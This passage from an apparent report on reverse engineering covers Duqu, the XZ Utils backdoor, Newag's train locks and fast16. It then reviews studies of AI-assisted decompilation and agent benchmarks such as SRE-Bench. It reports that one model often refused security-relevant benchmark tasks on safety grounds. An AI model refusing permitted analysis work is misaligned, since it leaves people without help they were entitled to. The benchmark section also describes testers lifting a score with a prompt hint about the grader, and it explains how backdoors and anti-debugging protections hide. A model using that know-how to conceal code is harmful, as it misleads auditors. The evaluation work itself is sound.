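Analysts understood the purpose of Duqu, a spying program related to Stuxnet, before they understood its design. Security companies first detected it in September 2011. Most of the victims were in Iran, and Kaspersky Lab (2012) inferred from the victims and the stolen data that the attackers wanted information about industrial control systems and Iranian organizations' business relations. But the part of Duqu that communicated with the attackers' servers looked unlike the rest, and Kaspersky's analysts could not tell what programming language its developers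 had used.

On March 7, 2012, Kaspersky's analysts asked the public for help identifying the programming language used in part of the Duqu malware. *The Mystery of the Duqu Framework*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes code organized into 60 classes, or types of object, with no references to the standard C++ functions found elsewhere in Duqu. The analysts had ruled out C++, Java, Python and many other languages. After "countless hours of analysis", they were "100% confident" that the developers had not used Visual C++, Microsoft's programming tool, and they specifically ruled out its 2008 version as the compiler.

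More than 200 comments and 60 emails followed. One reader was almost sure that the code did come from Microsoft's compiler, because it used the register `esi` first for temporary values and had `pop ecx` where other compilers use `add esp, 4`. Several people suggested that the code was written in C in an object-oriented style.

Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky analyst, then wrote C code for one of the functions and tried different compilers and settings. Securelist's *The mystery of Duqu Framework solved* reports that the 2008 version of Microsoft's compiler, with two particular options, produced exactly the same instructions as in Duqu. The 2005 version produced slightly different ones, and so did the 2008 version when he reordered the operations. Kaspersky Lab, whose analysts had previously ruled out this compiler, announced the result on March 20, 13 days after its appeal.

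The match did not show whether the developers had used macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code before compilation) or copied the same code by hand. Soumenkov thought macros more likely because so many functions looked alike, but he considered it nearly impossible to tell from the binary which method they had used.

The mistake about the compiler also affected Kaspersky's guesses about purpose. While the language seemed unknown, the company's chief security expert suggested that the attackers might have created it partly to stop outsiders from understanding the operation. Once the language turned out to be C, the company offered more ordinary explanations. The developers may have distrusted C++ or wanted code that worked with many compilers.

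### XZ Utils: half a second too slow

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux and other systems. Even though its source is public, someone hid a backdoor in version 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on March 9. Andres Freund, a software developer, revealed the backdoor on March 29.

Freund noticed that remote logins to his computers were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a rejected login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. Most of the extra time came from the backdoor's search through lists of function names in memory. If the search had been faster, he might have had no reason to investigate.

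Reading the public source would probably not have exposed the backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in two compressed files disguised as test data. The line that started the unpacking was only in the project's release packages, so a reviewer would have had to compare those with the source repository to find it. The unpacking script also ran only when someone built a package for certain Linux distributions, so a reviewer who compiled the library in the ordinary way would have got a clean copy.

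Freund, who says he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, relied mainly on dynamic analysis. The backdoor stayed inactive under some conditions, such as when a common terminal setting was present, so he could record which instructions the processor ran with the backdoor active and inactive, then look for where the recordings diverged. He found that the backdoor redirected a function the login program uses to check a user's key.

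When Freund published his report, he had not yet worked out what the new code checked for. Because it ran before the user had logged in, he thought it probably gave someone access or let them run commands. This partial understanding was enough for him to advise people to upgrade as soon as possible.

Evidence of intent came from the files and the project's records. An honest developer would have little reason to hide a program in test data that no test used. Freund also considered whether an intruder had taken over the account of the developer who added the files, but he thought this less likely because the developer had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists.

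### The Newag trains: a dispute over who wrote the locks

Several Impuls passenger trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after visits to independent workshops, including one run by Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). According to RailTarget, Newag attributed this to a "safety system", although no such system appeared in the trains' 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

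Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) describes the group's conclusion that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to lock under certain conditions. One condition was standing still for more than 21 days, and another was being inside certain areas on the map, which covered independent workshops. One train locked itself every year on November 21 and December 21 and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had scheduled that train's maintenance for November 2021.

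The researchers unlocked trains by changing values in the memory that stores settings. Their success is strong evidence that they understood the code's behavior. They did not modify the train with the date lock, because removing the lock would have meant changing the program itself, and the new version would have needed safety certification.

The conditions are also evidence of purpose. A programmer might add a location check for many reasons, but one that covers competitors' workshops is hard to explain as an accident. Poland's computer emergency response team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. The software does not show who added the locks, which is what the two sides dispute.

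Newag denies having put them there. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesperson told Woźniak that the company's source code contained no such function, and also mentioned a theory that SPS's hackers had changed the software and caused the faults. But Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software.

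Woźniak, who is openly critical of Newag, points out that this contradicts the theory about the hackers. It does not rule out tampering by someone else, but other evidence makes that less likely. The locks appeared in several operators' trains, and the separate system that controls the drivers' displays also seems to have used a 21-day limit, after which it showed a copyright infringement warning.

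*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, July 2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. Woźniak puts the company's claim at almost six million złoty, or about €1.4 million. The European Union's highest court has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if the correction disables a function. Newag argues that the researchers only changed a stored value and repaired nothing, so they had no need to decompile the software. Woźniak replies that they could not have known which value to change without understanding the program.

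At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. The court had not yet ruled on either side's claims.

### Video games: an exact answer to check against

Hobbyists who decompile commercial video games want source code that people can read and modify. They can see what a game does by playing it, and they can often test their work as Soumenkov tested his Duqu code, by the standard of perfect decompilation.

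In the `is_locked` function, for example, an optimizing compiler can turn the original condition, `failures >= 5`, into the bytes `83 FF 04`, while the faulty `failures > 5` becomes `83 FF 05`. Comparing the two files immediately shows the error and its location. But the test requires the right compiler and settings, which can take time to find.

An AI agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes with the original's and try again without asking a person whether the result is right. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) identified this automatic check as the reason the work suits AI agents. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild games' source code, which used to take teams of volunteers years. On October 15, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because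 AI had broken the community side of the work.

People may be applying similar methods to malware. In *How the mighty have fallen*, Amir (2026) reported in September that someone had recreated Stuxnet's source code, possibly using decompiled binaries and AI, and posted it on GitHub.

An exact match proves much less about a program's purpose than about its behavior. An auditor could use the same test to confirm that a readable reconstruction of `check_login` matches the binary. The reconstruction would match only if it accepted the password `svc-7731`, and the auditor would still have to decide whether that password belonged there.

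### Programs that nobody has found or explained

These cases prove that people can recover a program's behavior and much of its design without source, and sometimes its purpose. But they are no guide to how often people fail, because nobody can describe a backdoor that remains undiscovered, and analysts have less reason to publish an investigation that led nowhere. The published cases would look much the same whether analysts could explain 90% of such programs or 5%.

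The known programs often went unrecognized for years:

| Program | Earliest known trace | Recognized | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | August 2005 | 2019 | About 14 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2005 | By February 2013 | About 7 years |
| Duqu | August 2007 | September 2011 | About 4 years |
| Stuxnet, later versions | June 2009 | June 2010 | 1 year |
| XZ Utils backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | About 5 weeks |

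The typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table cannot include programs that are still hidden. Several of the known ones were noticed because they caused problems. Zetter Zero Day reports that people discovered Stuxnet only after it had spread beyond Natanz and made computers crash. The XZ Utils backdoor slowed logins, and the Newag locks stopped trains. A hidden function that causes no trouble until someone uses it is much less likely to attract attention.

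Analysts of famous malware also get help that an ordinary audit would not. Symantec had many people working on Stuxnet, and hundreds of strangers offered Kaspersky suggestions about Duqu. The time these investigations took is therefore a poor guide to how long one analyst would need for an obscure program.

Malware can go unrecognized for years after someone submits it to a scanning service. Stuxnet 0.5 was submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than five years before Symantec described it. According to Zetter Zero Day, someone uploaded fast16, another sabotage program, to a similar service in October 2017, and it went unnoticed for two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* explains that researchers at the security company SentinelOne found it while looking for early malware that contained Lua, a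 small scripting language.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the fast16 sample in 2019, but for years, repeated attempts to decipher it failed. He and Vitaly Kamluk eventually used AI, and in April 2026 they announced that fast16 interfered with software for high-precision calculations. They suggested three programs as possible targets and suspected that the attackers wanted to disrupt simulations of nuclear explosions.

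A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and identified another target, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as explosions. The most revealing clue was that Fast16 starts changing results when the simulated material reaches a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec explains that it can reach 30 only under the shock compression of a nuclear implosion device. As with Stuxnet, analysts needed knowledge from outside computing to interpret the code, and nuclear experts helped.

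Symantec's researchers told Zetter Zero Day that fast16 might target one more program, which they could not identify. It is also unclear what the attackers wanted the engineers to believe. Zetter Zero Day reports that the false results were probably meant to make successful tests look like failures, but Symantec's analysis leaves open whether the results would have suggested failure, success or a fault in the software.

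## Experiments on analysts who have AI help

AI helped two analysts decipher fast16 after years of failed attempts, but one success isn't enough to show how much AI usually helps. To measure that, researchers have to test how well people understand programs they analyze with and without an AI assistant.

### One program with help and one without

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues describe the most detailed experiment of this kind. They recruited 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of reverse engineering experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. All 48 had used AI for this work before.

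Each participant analyzed two binaries that the team had written for the study, each with 26 functions. RPC, compiled from 427 lines of source code, is a server that receives encoded, compressed and encrypted messages. Secrets, compiled from 461 lines, manages encrypted files for several users. Both contain weaknesses that let an outsider read a protected file, and participants had to write a report explaining how. They worked in IDA Pro, an analysis program that includes the Hex-Rays decompiler, and could not run the binaries.

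The team randomly chose which of the two programs each participant would work on with AI help. Participants could click to ask a model to summarize a function, suggest names, identify a known algorithm, look for vulnerabilities or explain a library call. These requests sent the model only that function, but participants could supply more context in a chat window. They consulted the AI 1,517 times over 109 hours of work, most often for a summary.

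Two researchers scored each report from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of seven predetermined facts and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points.

### Faster novices, unchanged experts

Basque and colleagues report that, without AI help, experts averaged 4.79 points and novices 3.12. These figures equal the paper's averages for all sessions, half of which included AI help, so the true unaided scores may be somewhat different. Experts and novices spent about the same time on each program, 67 and 70 minutes, so the experts' advantage was mainly in how much they understood. Novices in *RE-Mind* were much slower than experts, but that comparison included only people who solved both programs, whereas participants in this experiment could stop whenever they were satisfied.

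The main comparison uses points per minute. With AI help, novices improved from about 0.04 to 0.07, a rise of 98% before rounding. Experts averaged 0.08, and their small gain from AI was not statistically significant.

Points per minute is a questionable measure for an audit. Someone who stops after ten minutes with two correct facts scores 0.2 per minute, while someone who solves the whole program in 80 minutes scores 0.1. The novices' gain could mean that they understood more, finished sooner, or both.

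The aided novices' rate was also not significantly different from the experts', which the team describes as reaching expert level. But *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test for differences cannot show that two groups are the same. For the same reason, the experts' result does not prove that AI was useless to them. With only 24 aided and 24 unaided expert sessions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups also scored over a point higher on RPC than on Secrets. Random assignment prevents this gap from systematically favoring either condition, but the gap makes a real effect harder to detect.

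Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the AI let them understand functions faster, including at least 20 of the experts. Thirty-four felt more confident in their solutions. EURECOM, a research institute involved in the study, compares the experts' results with a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. In that trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, largely because they had to check and correct the output.

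### What earned points

The 14 set facts cover the programs' behavior, their design and some of their weaknesses:

| Kind of fact | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | Base64, run-length encoding, TEA | AES, DJB2 |
| Other behavior and design | It encrypts or hashes data; a certain numbered operation reads the protected file | It manages files; it can encrypt them; it stores a hash for each user in a file called `.shadow` |
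| Weaknesses | A fixed name and password, `admin` and `secret`; random numbers that depend on the time | Easily guessed encryption keys; a command that can open files in other users' folders |

Participants could earn every point without working out whether anyone meant to do harm. For example, they earned a point for reporting the fixed password in RPC, which resembles `svc-7731` in `check_login`, but did not have to say whether it was a backdoor, a forgotten test or a careless way to set up an administrator's account. The experiment therefore measures how well people recover behavior and design, but provides almost no evidence of how well they recover purpose.

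Participants could also score fairly well without learning anything that would worry an auditor. A participant who reported only that RPC encrypts its data and uses Base64, run-length encoding and TEA would earn four points, slightly more than the novice average of 3.79 on that program. The scoring added points for correct facts but deducted none for errors, so a report with a false accusation could score as well as one without.

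As in the earlier experiments, participants also knew that there was something to find, which an auditor would not.

### Standard algorithms and the rest of the code

The AI was best at recognizing widely published and documented algorithms. Basque and colleagues checked the function names that people and the AI chose against the originals, and accepted any name with the same meaning.

| Functions | Correct names from the AI | Correct names from people |
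|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement standard algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

People did about equally well on standard algorithms and less familiar functions, while the AI's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on the less familiar ones. The team reports the AI's advantage on standard algorithms as significant, but the p-value is given as 0.4, which would not be significant and is probably a misprint. The difference between people and the AI on the less familiar functions was not significant.

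Five of the 14 set facts are the names of standard algorithms, so the scoring favored the help the AI was best at giving. An auditor would benefit less from that help, because a backdoor is more likely to be in code specific to the program. Even a correct name does not show that the code follows the published algorithm. A function correctly named `base64_decode` could contain an extra comparison. This is why the analyst who recognized Blowfish still tested it against an open-source version.

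The experts' times show a similar pattern, differing significantly with AI help on six functions. Aided experts were more than twice as fast on four of these, all standard algorithms, but took at least three times as long on the other two, which contained the program's own logic. Basque and colleagues think experts used the time they saved to study the unfamiliar code more closely. If so, AI help could improve an audit without making it faster, but these experts' understanding did not measurably improve.

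### Names that people write for themselves

With AI help, the average number of names, types and comments in a participant's copy of the program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. The names, types and comments that participants wrote themselves correlated with higher scores, but those that came directly from the AI did not.

One explanation is that naming a function makes an analyst decide what it does, a step the analyst can skip if the AI supplies the name. Consistent with this, people who read an AI summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to earn more points per minute. But the causation could also run the other way, because someone who already understands a program has more to write down. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to name functions themselves or accept the AI's names.

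The number of named functions is a poor measure of an audit's progress once AI can fill in the names. A manager who saw 84 annotations instead of 54 might wrongly conclude that an expert had understood about 50% more of the code.

Basque and colleagues also compared the ten people who scored the most points per minute on their aided program with the ten who scored the fewest. Both groups made about the same total number of requests, but the top ten made 1.7 requests per function and the bottom ten made 3.4. Nine of the top ten usually finished asking about a function on their first visit to it. The team therefore recommends using AI early. But someone who understands a function immediately doesn't need to return with more questions, so the habit may result from good performance rather than cause it.

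### False leads

Twenty of the 96 reports described some part of a program incorrectly. Ten came from sessions with AI help and ten from sessions without it, so there is no sign that AI made mistakes more common overall.

AI help did introduce a different kind of mistake. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of an array, after the AI suggested it when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The suggestions concerned three different functions, and these participants spent more than twice as long on those functions as others did on average.

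`check_login` could lead to the same mistake. It copies a variable-length message into a fixed array, which is the usual pattern of a buffer overflow, but the length field is one byte and the array has room for any length it can hold. A model that did not account for the size of the length field would report a flaw. An analyst would have to check the sizes of both the field and the array to dismiss the warning.

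EURECOM writes that false ideas from the AI misled participants in about 20% of sessions. That overstates the paper's finding, since 20 of the 96 reports contained a misunderstanding of any kind, including reports from people who had no AI. The three invented flaws amount to 6% of the 48 sessions with AI help, although the AI may also have contributed to some of the other mistakes in those sessions.

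Participants who more often asked the AI to find vulnerabilities tended to score lower. This feature was used only 34 times in total, and people who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it. But it is the feature closest to what an auditor needs, and several participants distrusted it.

False reassurance from the AI could end an audit too early, whereas a false warning wastes time. The experiment did not measure how often an AI summary led someone to skip code that mattered, but one expert said that relying on the AI had sometimes made them miss important details.

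### Names that people liked but did not benefit from

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested only one kind of help, the names and types that a model adds to decompiled code. Their 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. Each participant read four functions of up to 50 lines from open-source projects and answered two questions about each. They saw each function either as plain Hex-Rays output or with names and types from DIRTY, with the version chosen at random. DIRTY is the model introduced in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*.

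The AI's names and types made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. These estimates are imprecise: going by their standard errors, the odds of a correct answer could have changed by anywhere from a 40% fall to a 45% rise, and the time per question could have been anywhere from seven seconds shorter to a minute longer.

The effect also varied between functions. The worst result was for `postorder`, a function that goes through a tree and calls another function on each item. Participants had to say which of its three inputs was the tree, which was the function to call, and which held additional information. DIRTY chose sensible labels but attached two of them to the wrong inputs. It named the additional information `cmp` and gave it a type that means "comparison function", while it named the function to call `e`.

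The correct answer was in the body of the code, where the line `ret = (e)(cmp, t)` calls `e` and passes `cmp` to it. Nearly half of the people who saw DIRTY's version still answered incorrectly, while almost everyone with the plain output got it right. When asked to explain their reasoning, those who were right said they had looked at how the code used each input, whereas those who were wrong had relied on the names and types.

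Despite this, participants clearly preferred DIRTY's variable names to those from Hex-Rays. Their opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Across all the functions, people who answered incorrectly thought more highly of DIRTY's types than people who answered correctly did. On one function, DIRTY's version helped people answer faster and more accurately, but many complained that its types had hindered them.

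Yang and colleagues also checked whether people did better when the AI's names were more similar to the originals, and found no consistent relationship. Of the automatic similarity scores, three had no significant correlation with correct answers, one correlated positively and one negatively. By most measures, people answered more slowly when the names were more similar. But there were only four functions, each with one score per measure, so differences in the functions' difficulty could produce any of these results. The experiment does not support using similarity scores to predict how well people will understand code, but it is too small to rule out a connection.

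### A test that asked about purpose

In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether AI helps people recover a program's purpose. They gave cybersecurity students three hours to work out the intent of a small malware sample written for the study. In the fictional scenario, a government has banned every mention of small mammals. The malware adds web addresses about squirrels to the user's browsing history, saves a manifesto praising squirrels, tries to create an account called `squirrellover` and repeatedly opens a picture of a squirrel. A correct answer had to say that the program was meant to incriminate its user.

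Some students had comments and a chat window from REx86, a small model that the team had trained on assembly code. Others used the same model without that training, and nine worked without AI. In the REx86 group, 53% identified the intent, compared with 31% of those using the untrained model and 33% of those without AI, but with so few students these differences could be chance. Students with REx86 rated their model higher for explaining individual lines than the other AI group rated theirs. On average, however, both AI groups disagreed that their model had improved their understanding of the program as a whole.

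The success rate without AI is surprisingly low for a program that has only two functions and hides its text with a trivial cipher. The analysis of 43 students also leaves out 17 whom the team had removed for poor results in earlier assignments. However, the participants were students, not professionals, and a rate based on three correct answers out of nine is very uncertain.

Even the successful students did not work out the purpose from the binary alone, because the researchers had told them about the law. Without that information, a program that fills a computer with squirrels would look like a prank.

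### Experiments with newer models

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Basque's participants could choose between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few others from around 2024, and DIRTY is older still. Doria and colleagues have since found that some 2026 models, working alone, understand the same two binaries about as well as the best participants. A current assistant would probably give better advice than Basque's participants got. It might also make people less inclined to check that advice, but we cannot tell from an experiment with 2024 models how much this would matter.

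Recent studies with human participants mostly ask for their opinions. In *BinXSight*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) present a tool that summarizes whole binaries, taking an average of 24 seconds for programs with about 3,400 functions. They asked 27 experts to rate the summaries and report that the summaries help people understand a program quickly. But an expert can find a summary clear and useful without knowing what it leaves out, and Yang's participants liked names that did not help them. In a smaller study by Wang and colleagues, 12 people voted for the decompiled version they found most helpful while looking at the original source code, which a real analyst would not have.

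Specialists can also compare an AI's report with their own analysis. *TraceRAG* (2025) describes a tool that writes reports on Android malware, and members of Google's Android security team reviewed those reports. In 56% of 25 responses about confirmed malware, they said the tool had correctly identified the malicious functions. This is better evidence than a general rating, but it measures the AI's accuracy, not how well a person would judge the same program with the AI's help.

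*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 papers published up to July 2026. It finds that studies differ so much in their assumptions about the analyst's role that it is hard to separate what a model can do from what an expert contributed.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of ordinary programming, reports that coding agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding of the code, even though they have the source. The researchers tested comprehension by showing people a mixture of real function names from their own programs and plausible invented ones, and asking which were real. A similar test would suit AI-aided reverse engineering, because it would measure what the analyst has understood separately from what the AI has written in the report.

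## Tests of AI agents that analyze binaries alone

An AI agent working alone decides what to read, when to stop and what to report, whereas in the experiments with AI assistants a person decided what to ask. In 2026, researchers tested agents on small programs that people had already analyzed, on larger programs with set tasks, and on binaries that might contain a backdoor. The backdoor search is the closest of the three to an audit and has the lowest published scores, although these come from older models.

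### The same two binaries without a person

Doria and colleagues gave nine models the two binaries that Basque and colleagues had written for their experiment. Each model analyzed each binary five times using 61 tools in IDA Pro, such as ones that decompile a function or find the code that calls it. Like the human participants, the models could not run the programs. Their reports earned one point for each of the seven predetermined facts they identified. GPT-5.1 graded the reports and agreed with the consensus of three people on 94.5% of a sample of 200 points.

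The human reference for each binary was the ten people who had earned the most points per minute. These are some of the average scores:

| Analyst | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
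| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The three best models took about 11 minutes per binary, while the ten best people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a model being more than one point worse than the best people. They chose it because a test for differences cannot show that a model is as good as those people. They subtracted the human average from the model's average, then calculated the lowest true difference consistent with the variation in scores. A model passes if this lower bound is above −1.

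GPT-5.5 Pro passed on RPC, with a difference of 0.1 and a lower bound of about −0.3, calculated from the rounded scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 also passed on both binaries, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other six models did not. When the team pooled GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the group failed on RPC, with a difference of −1.5 and a lower bound of −2.2.

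A model could score within one point of the best people despite a serious omission, such as always missing RPC's fixed name and password while finding the other six facts.

It is also unclear whether the people in the comparison worked without AI. The paper calls them unassisted in one place, but its groups of ten, 28 and ten add up to all 48 participants, about half of whom had AI help on each binary. Both programs were also public before some of the models' training ended, so those models may have seen the source code.

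### What the original source added

Doria and colleagues also compared results from a stripped binary with results from its source, a comparison missing from the experiments on people. They changed the decompiling tool to return each function's original source. The average score across all nine models rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets.

The three best models gained only 0.27 and 0.07 points, which the team counts as practically no change. But they had already averaged 6.7 and 6.1 points without the source, so even perfect reports could not have raised their scores by a full point. They evidently did not need the source to find these 14 facts. The experiment cannot show how much the source would help them with harder questions.

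When the three models had the source, the share of functions they opened fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets. Reading less saves time when the question is known in advance, but an auditor would worry about the two thirds of the functions in Secrets that the models never opened.

The weaker models benefited more when the team put the whole decompiled program into the prompt, so that they did not have to fetch functions one by one. This change raised the average score of all nine models by 2.09 points on RPC and 0.84 on Secrets. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC. It could evidently understand the code but had trouble using the tools to explore it. Providing a full disassembly did not reliably improve the overall average, so decompilation helps models as well as people.

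### Reading almost everything once

The best agents and the best people opened similar shares of each program, but in a different order. On RPC, people mostly followed calls from one function to the next and kept returning to code they had seen. In a typical human session, 86% of function views were repeats, compared with 8% for an agent. Agents usually jumped to a function with no direct connection to the last one, and these jumps made up 82% of their moves, compared with 7% for people. Doria and colleagues call the agents' pattern "greedy fetching".

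The agents could rename functions and add comments, but the best ones never did. They relied on the text already in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. A human analyst's names and comments let a colleague follow the work later, but an agent that adds none leaves only its report and a log of its actions.

Greedy fetching also depends on the program fitting into the context window. To see how often real programs fit, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 Windows and Linux binaries. For models that can hold at least a million tokens, the share of binaries whose decompiled code was too long ranged from 1.9% for those that come with Linux to 39.1% for Windows applications. Disassembly took up about twice as much space. The sample left out packed programs and some others whose real code is hidden from a decompiler, which an analyst might also receive.

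An agent may not understand a program even if it fits in the agent's context window. The programs RPC and Secrets were so small that the best agents used no more than 6% of their context windows.

### Larger programs that no model has seen

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, introduced SRE-Bench, a test with larger programs. Reverse engineers spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs and keep the source private, so a model cannot have memorized them. The programs average about 16,900 lines in C, C++, Rust or Go. Sixteen of them come in eight ordinary builds and eight protected ones. The other three are firmware programs with their own defenses, and they come in two builds each. Each of the 262 resulting binaries has six tasks, for a total of 1,572.

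The grader tests whether an agent can use its understanding of a program, not whether it can write a report. One program is a dungeon game with hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play and are missing from the manual. The agent has to submit a sequence of player actions that triggers them. For another program, a harmless imitation of malware, the agent has to write a cleanup tool. The grader infects a test system, runs the tool and checks that the malicious changes are gone and the user's files are intact.

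In a small comparison within the study, two models failed only on programs that were both large and private. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both fully solved all eight builds of a private compression program of about 1,100 lines. They did the same with a much larger public program in which the team had changed only about 200 lines. On the benchmark's large private compression programs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly 10 to 30 times the cost. High scores on RPC and Secrets, which are both small and public, are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a large unknown program.

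### From 31.5% to 88%

The first SRE-Bench results covered five models. According to a summary by DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, the best agent fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported much higher figures for the company's new model, 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% within four. Part of the increase comes from a different test setup.

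The later version of the paper by Spence and colleagues has results from a public setup and an unconstrained one. In the public setup, every model kept its usual safeguards and ran in the same simple agent program, with at most 500 steps and six hours per run. In the unconstrained setup, which is not available to customers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their companies' own agent programs without cybersecurity safeguards or limits on time and cost. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

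| Model | Public setup | Unconstrained, one attempt | Unconstrained, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (public), Mythos 5.1 (unconstrained) | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | Not tested | Not tested |

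Changing only the setup raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 31.5% in the public setup to 55.8% in the one without constraints, so a fair comparison with the new model has to use the same setup for both. The new model scored much higher in each, reaching 82.3% in the public setup and 88.0% without constraints.

OpenAI's table of results appears to mix the two setups. It lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, which matches the public result, beside unconstrained scores for OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, reached 82.1% without constraints. Anthropic's testers had raised that score from 76.3% by adding one sentence to the prompt that explained how the grader judged the malware cleanup.

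The public percentages also leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused on security grounds, so only 181 of its 262 runs were graded. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the test's public leaderboard, counts such runs as failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 57% of the binaries by that rule. This figure better reflects what an ordinary customer would have got from it. When it answered, it was quick and fairly cheap, averaging 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary.

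The 99.2% figure is the share of binaries for which at least one of GPT-6 Astra's four attempts was correct, as judged by a grader with access to the answers. The model solved 191 binaries on all four attempts, failed all four on two, and had mixed results on the other 69. Spence and colleagues did not test whether an agent or a person could pick out the correct solutions, so the 99.2% applies only to a user who can always recognize one. A user who picks one attempt at random would get a correct solution 88% of the time.

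In some tasks, the agent can check its own work. If it has written a decoder for a compression program, it can compress a file with the original program and see whether the decoder restores it. But in the game, the agent gets no feedback when an action triggers a hidden behavior. Without constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% of the compression binaries on one attempt but only 12.5% of the game binaries. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were nearly 100% and 68%. The lack of feedback probably explains part of the gap, though the two kinds of program also differ in other ways.

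### Obfuscation against agents

Quarkslab, a French security company that develops obfuscation tools, has also tested AI on obfuscated code. SRE-Bench includes the same programs with and without protection, which allows a direct comparison. Its protection suite uses 44 techniques, more than half of which have no public version.

One of these techniques uses the result of a debugger check to calculate the key that decrypts the protected program's code. If an analyst attaches a debugger, the key is wrong and the code cannot be decrypted. When a program only checks for a debugger and quits, an analyst can easily defeat it by removing the check, but the protected programs have no separate check to remove.

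In the public setup, protecting the binaries cut the average number of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol completed, out of six, from 4.69 to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each completed task cost 1.5 times as much as on unprotected binaries.

In the unconstrained results, Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, fully solved 53.9% of the unprotected binaries and between 50% and 53% with each type of protection. Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore have collapsed because protection made the work too long for the public limits, not because it made the work impossible. The safeguards and the agent software also differed, so the limits may not be the whole explanation. Spence and colleagues say that their suite is meant to make analysis take more effort and is not unbreakable.

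One defense tested was adding messages that politely asked AI agents not to reverse-engineer the program. Capable agents recognized in a single step that the messages had no effect, and in one case a message helped an agent find the protected code.

Stripping names from the binaries hardly affected the best agents. On unprotected binaries, it lowered the scores of the four weakest models by more than half and those of GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models by 10–15%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Students in the Java experiments, by contrast, were much slower without names. Spence and colleagues report no scores for people on SRE-Bench, so nobody knows how an expert would do on these programs.

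### Searching for a backdoor that may not exist

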